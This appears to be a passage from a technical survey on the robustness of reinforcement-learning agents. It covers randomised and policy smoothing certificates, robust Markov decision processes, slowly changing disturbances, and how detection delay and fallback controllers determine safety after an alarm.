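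According to Sadhuka and colleagues, Prinster and co-authors developed weighted conformal test martingales that let a system adapt while in use and help find the cause of a decline in performance. The weights describe the changes the operator expects, so growth in the martingale's value is evidence of an unexpected change or of wrong weights.

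## Robustness guarantees and fallbacks for whole episodes

To prevent a failure after an alarm, either the policy has to tolerate the disturbance or another controller has to take over in time. Some policies provably tolerate any disturbance up to a certain size. Proving this for a whole episode is harder than for a single prediction, because later disturbances can depend on what happened earlier.

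### Randomised smoothing for a single prediction

Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and co-authors developed for classifiers in 2019, makes a prediction provably stable under small changes to the input. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the original classifier is most likely to predict after Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the input (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

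Suppose someone also shifts the input by a distance B. The noisy input still has a Gaussian distribution with the same spread, but its centre has moved by B. The old and new distributions overlap, so a class that had probability p before the shift still has a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The class remains the most likely one as long as this value is above 1/2. The prediction therefore cannot change within a radius of σ × Φ⁻¹(p), the formula that *SafeMed-R1* (2025) applies to a model that reasons about medical images. For p = 0.95, the radius is 1.645σ.

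The formula comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Among all classifiers that assign probability p to the class on the original input, the lemma identifies the one whose probability for that class falls most after the shift. For two Gaussians of equal spread, this worst-case classifier has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the shift.

### Why the proof fails over an episode

An agent can add fresh noise to every observation, but the robustness proof requires the attacker's disturbance not to depend on that noise. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) gives a two-step example in which the agent's first action can reveal something about the noise in its first observation, and an attacker can use this to choose the second disturbance.

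Suppose the attacker raises the second reading when the first noise value is positive and lowers it when that value is negative. In a plot of the two noisy readings, one half of the Gaussian cloud moves up and the other half moves down. The result is not a shifted Gaussian, so the overlap calculation no longer applies. Noise in one reading can also affect the next without an attacker. For example, if the noise makes a robot turn towards the sun, glare will disturb its next camera image.

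### Policy smoothing

Kumar and colleagues proved a guarantee that allows for this dependence. In their method, policy smoothing, the agent adds independent Gaussian noise to each observation before choosing an action. The disturbances ε₁ to ε_T have a single budget for the whole episode:

√(‖ε₁‖² + … + ‖ε_T‖²) ≤ B.

An attacker can spread this budget over many steps or use it all on one, and can base each disturbance on everything that has happened so far. Let p be the probability of success with the noise but without an attack. By the theorem, the probability of success under any attack within the budget is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ), the same formula as for a single prediction.

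Kumar and colleagues prove this with an adaptive version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. They first show that an attacker gains nothing by acting randomly. They then convert the attack, one step at a time, into one that uses the whole budget on the first number in the first observation, and show that this leaves the worst-case probability unchanged.

A likelihood ratio gives a shorter way to check the result. Let η_t be the total change to observation t, including both noise and disturbance. The environment's probabilities are the same with and without the attack, so they cancel. If the attacker uses the whole budget, the logarithm of the ratio is

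(η₁·ε₁ + … + η_T·ε_T)/σ² − B²/(2σ²).

Without the attack, η_t is pure noise, so each term η_t·ε_t/σ² is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance ‖ε_t‖²/σ² given everything before it. The attacker can use the past to decide how to divide the budget, but the variances always add up to B²/σ². The sum is therefore exactly Gaussian with that variance, as it would be if the attacker used the whole budget at the first step, so adapting does not help the attacker in the worst case.

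If p = 0.95 and B = σ, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645 and the guarantee is Φ(0.645), which is 0.74. If B = 2σ, the guarantee falls to 0.36. In practice, p has to be estimated from test episodes. If 9,500 of 10,000 episodes succeed, the lower 95% confidence limit for p is about 0.946, which reduces the guarantee for B = σ to 0.73. This estimate treats the episodes as i.i.d. but assumes nothing about the steps within them, which need not form a Markov process.

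The theorem also covers rewards other than success or failure. In Cartpole, where the agent earns one point for each step it keeps a pole upright, the expected reward is the sum of the probabilities that the pole is still upright at each step. Adding the lower bounds on those probabilities gives a lower bound on the expected reward.

No tighter bound is possible without assumptions about the task. Kumar and colleagues show this with a one-step game in which the agent wins if the first number in its noisy observation is below a threshold. An attacker who adds B to that number lowers the probability of winning to exactly the theorem's bound.

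### Guarantees for each step and for the episode

Earlier methods check each action separately, to guarantee that no permitted disturbance can change it. If this guarantee holds at every step, the total reward cannot change either. But if it fails at even one step, the agent may reach states it would not otherwise have visited, and these methods give no useful guarantee for the episode. A guarantee on total reward allows some actions to change, such as those in Pong while the ball is far from the paddle, most of which matter little.

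The advantage of per-step guarantees is that the permitted disturbance does not shrink as the episode gets longer. Under a whole-episode budget, a sensor error of 0.1σ at every step adds up to 0.1σ × √T. Over 100 steps the total is σ, and an agent with p = 0.95 keeps its guarantee of 0.74. Over 1,000 steps, a full walk for the Ant, the total is 3.16σ and the guarantee falls to about 0.06. The whole-episode method is therefore better suited to brief disturbances than to a small sensor fault that lasts the whole episode.

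In 2021, Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on Cartpole, Mountain Car and the Atari games Pong and Freeway. They also attacked undefended agents, saving the attack budget for steps where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. In Cartpole and in a version of Pong that ended after one goal, smoothed agents were guaranteed more reward than undefended agents earned under attack. Attacks on the smoothed agents did much less damage than the guarantee allowed, either because the guarantee was too pessimistic for these games or because the attacks were weak.

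The guarantee was useless for a full game of Pong, which continues until one player has scored 21 goals. The rounds of a real game are almost separate, so an attacker would need about five times the budget to damage each of 25 rounds as badly as a single round. But the theorem must also hold for games in which one early disturbance affects every later reward, so its guarantee is no stronger when rounds are nearly independent.

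The noise can also make agents perform worse when there is no attack. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) applied standard randomised smoothing to agents that plan routes around each other. With σ = 0.10, the success rate without an attack dropped to about 65% for all the methods tested. The paper therefore recommends using the trained policies without smoothing, but the guarantee does not apply to them.

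### Later work on certified rewards

Two later studies change how the policy is trained. One of them, *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025), keeps the guarantee from policy smoothing but trains the agent to widen the gap between its estimated values for the best and second-best actions, so that noise is less likely to change the chosen action. A second network, trained in the usual way, keeps the value estimates from becoming too high.

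In a version of Cartpole where the agent sees the last five observations, this doubled the guaranteed reward at σ = 0.4 compared with ordinary training on noisy observations. The gains were smaller on Atari games. The method is for agents that choose from a limited set of actions, so it would not directly suit the Ant's continuous torques.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, replace the average reward with a measure that penalises variable results:

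(1/β) × log E[exp(β × total reward)], with β below 0.

For normally distributed rewards, this equals the mean plus β/2 times the variance. With β = −0.02, a policy with mean reward 100 and standard deviation 20 scores 96, while a steadier one with mean 98 and standard deviation 5 scores 97.75.

Risk-averse training generally raised the guaranteed score, especially when the attack budget was large. Too much risk aversion lowered it again because the policies became overly cautious. Li and colleagues found that average reward rose and fell in the same way. The best level of risk aversion for training can therefore differ from the level the user wants in the final evaluation.

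### Robust Markov decision processes

Policy smoothing protects against false observations but assumes the environment itself behaves as usual. A stiff joint or a strong wind changes the transition rule. A robust Markov decision process allows for such changes by replacing the single transition rule with a set of possible rules, called the uncertainty set. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst rule in the set, as if nature were an opponent choosing the rule.

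Most methods assume that the uncertainty set is rectangular. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines a set as s-rectangular if the transition probabilities in each state can vary independently of those in every other state. In an sa-rectangular set, they can also vary independently for each action. A robot's unknown mass breaks this assumption because the same mass affects the transition probabilities in every state.

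Rectangularity makes planning tractable because the worst case can be computed one state at a time. If v(s) is the worst-case value of state s, then

v(s) = max over the policy at s, min over the rules at s, of E[r + γ × v(s′)],

where γ is the discount factor. The worst choices for the separate states always combine into a rule that belongs to the set. Without rectangularity, they may contradict each other.

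For example, suppose a drone takes 30 minutes to deliver a parcel and 30 minutes to return in still air. If a steady wind blows along the route at a quarter of the drone's airspeed, one leg takes 40 minutes and the other takes 24, for a total of 64. The two legs are different states because the drone carries the parcel on only one of them. A rectangular set that allows the wind to blow either way in each state therefore permits a headwind on both legs, for a total of 80 minutes. If the drone's battery lasts 70 minutes, a planner using this set would reject the trip, even though it is safe in any steady wind of that strength.

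Removing the assumption can make planning much harder. Grand-Clément shows that for general uncertainty sets, even calculating the worst-case reward of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The proof uses a network in which only one node gives a reward, and the worst case delays each return to that node as long as possible. The longest possible delay comes from a tour that visits every other node exactly once, and deciding whether such a tour exists is NP-hard.

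*Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) presents a method guaranteed to find the global optimum, but the problem remains NP-hard in general. According to *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024), any non-rectangular set that still permits state-by-state calculation gives the same results as some rectangular set, so using one is not an easy compromise.

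Planning separately for each state can also hide the value of memory. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, nature decides once which of two actions leads to a reward. A policy without memory can do no better than choose at random every time. A policy with memory chooses at random once, then uses the result to choose correctly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, its worst-case total reward is 4.3, compared with 2.4 for the best policy without memory. Similarly, if the wind is known to be steady, a drone's controller can use a headwind on the way out to predict a tailwind on the way back.

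### Disturbances that change slowly

Standard tests let an attacker add any disturbance up to size ε at each step, so a simulated wind could blow hard to the southeast at one step and to the northwest at the next. In *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) also limit the change between consecutive steps, usually to ε/5, so reversing a full-strength disturbance takes at least ten steps.

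The training method GRAD treats the agent and the attacker as players in a game and keeps a collection of policies for each. In every round, it trains a new agent against a mixture of past attackers, then a new attacker against a mixture of past agents. On five simulated robots with slowly changing disturbances to their observations, GRAD's average reward was 45% higher than the strongest alternative's. When the attacker disturbed the actions instead, GRAD's lead on Humanoid was 17% for standard attacks and 40% for slowly changing ones.

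These tests also show that standard attacks can make a policy look more robust than it is. An existing robust policy earned less against an attacker with a tight limit on how fast its attack could change than against attackers with looser limits. The looser limits allowed every attack that the tight one did, so the attackers with looser limits, which were neural networks that had to learn their strategies, had evidently not found the worst attack. Liang and colleagues suggest that a tight limit helps the attacker by leaving fewer strategies to search, and that a steady push in one direction is harder to resist than alternating pushes.

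*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to changes in the environment. Each simulated robot has three uncertain physical parameters, scaled from 0 to 1, that can move by at most 0.001 per step during training. A parameter therefore takes at least 1,000 steps to cross its full range. The paper adds this limit to two existing robust training methods, RARL and M2TD3, which otherwise let the parameters jump freely.

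The table averages results over five robots, including Ant and HalfCheetah. A score of 0 matches ordinary training and 1 matches M2TD3. Domain randomisation trains on randomly chosen parameters and aims for good average performance.

| Training method | Worst slow change | Worst fixed parameters | Average over fixed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | −0.08 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
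| RARL with slow changes | 1.46 | 0.92 | 1.53 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| M2TD3 with slow changes | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |

Training with slow changes improved both methods, which supports the view that allowing sudden jumps makes policies too cautious. But in the slow-change test, the improved RARL only matched the simpler method of domain randomisation, so a more realistic disturbance model does not guarantee an advantage over it.

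The averages also don't show that M2TD3 with slow changes did worse than standard M2TD3 on the Ant under its worst fixed parameters. It scored −0.06, about the same as ordinary training, while standard M2TD3 scored 1. The worst slow change was also only the worst that a trained attacker could find, so a worse one may exist. These results, like those for GRAD, therefore don't provide a guarantee, as policy smoothing does.

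### From an alarm to a safe state

No detector can distinguish disturbed episodes from normal ones if their trajectories have the same distribution, because an alarm is equally likely in both.

A correct alarm helps only if enough steps remain to reach safety. Suppose a fault in LunarLander would cause a crash after 334 steps and an emergency landing takes 100. In tests by Mittag and colleagues, the window detector had an average delay of 49 steps, which would leave 285 steps to land. PEDM's average delay of 272 steps would leave only 62, which is too few. The average delay can also be misleading. If nine alarms come after 10 steps and one comes after 500, the average is only 59, but the last alarm comes too late to prevent a crash. The useful measure for a fallback is therefore the share of faults detected in time.

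*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) argues that engineers should judge the whole robot, not only its learned components. An unusual camera image is harmless if it does not affect any decision, but a small error can be disastrous if it makes a delivery drone miss a pedestrian. A monitor should therefore use information from the whole system to predict, before a failure occurs, whether the robot will perform badly.

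Hodge and colleagues similarly argue that, before deployment, engineers should decide what the system will do immediately after an alert, how they will assess the alert and how they will correct the problem. The evidence that a system is safe applies only to the operating conditions it was designed for. If an alert means that the system may have left those conditions, the fallback needs its own evidence of safety outside them. The fallback also should not depend on the failed component. A drone with a faulty camera, for example, needs another way to find a landing place.

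The detector's delay affects how the robot must behave before any alarm. Suppose a wheeled robot has confirmed that the next 20 metres are clear when its camera fails. It continues at speed v until the alarm comes d seconds later, then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. To stop in time, it needs

v × d + v²/10 ≤ 20.

A faster detector lets the robot work faster at the same level of safety. The robot can travel at up to 14 metres per second if the alarm is immediate, 10 if it is delayed by one second, and 5.6 if it is delayed by three.

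A controller can plan its normal route and an emergency route together. At each step, it accepts the next part of the normal route only if a safe emergency route would still exist from every state the robot could reach before an alarm. This requires limits on the detection delay and on how the robot could move during it. If a disturbance can exceed those limits, the emergency route may no longer be safe.

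Whether a monitor is worth having depends on the risk of its fallback. Suppose 20 of 1,000 drone flights have a fault that would cause a crash, and the monitor catches 18 of them in time. With a false alarm rate of 5% per episode, it also interrupts 49 of the 980 normal flights. The fallback is an emergency landing, so the drones make 67 of them. If 1% of these landings end in a crash, the expected number of crashes falls from 20 to about 2.7. If 30% do, it rises to about 22, and the drones would be safer without the monitor.

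Stopping is not always a safe fallback. A drone cannot safely switch off its motors in the air, and a language-model agent that stops halfway through moving records between two databases may leave both wrong. A mild problem may not require a separate controller if the policy has been trained to recover from its own mistakes, as with DAgger.

Returning to normal operation requires a separate check. The detector was trained on episodes from the usual policy, but the fallback controller produces different movements and observations. The detector's scores may therefore stay high after the fault has gone, or fall because the robot is standing still even though the fault remains. A low score justifies switching back only if engineers have also tested the detector on episodes that the fallback controlled.
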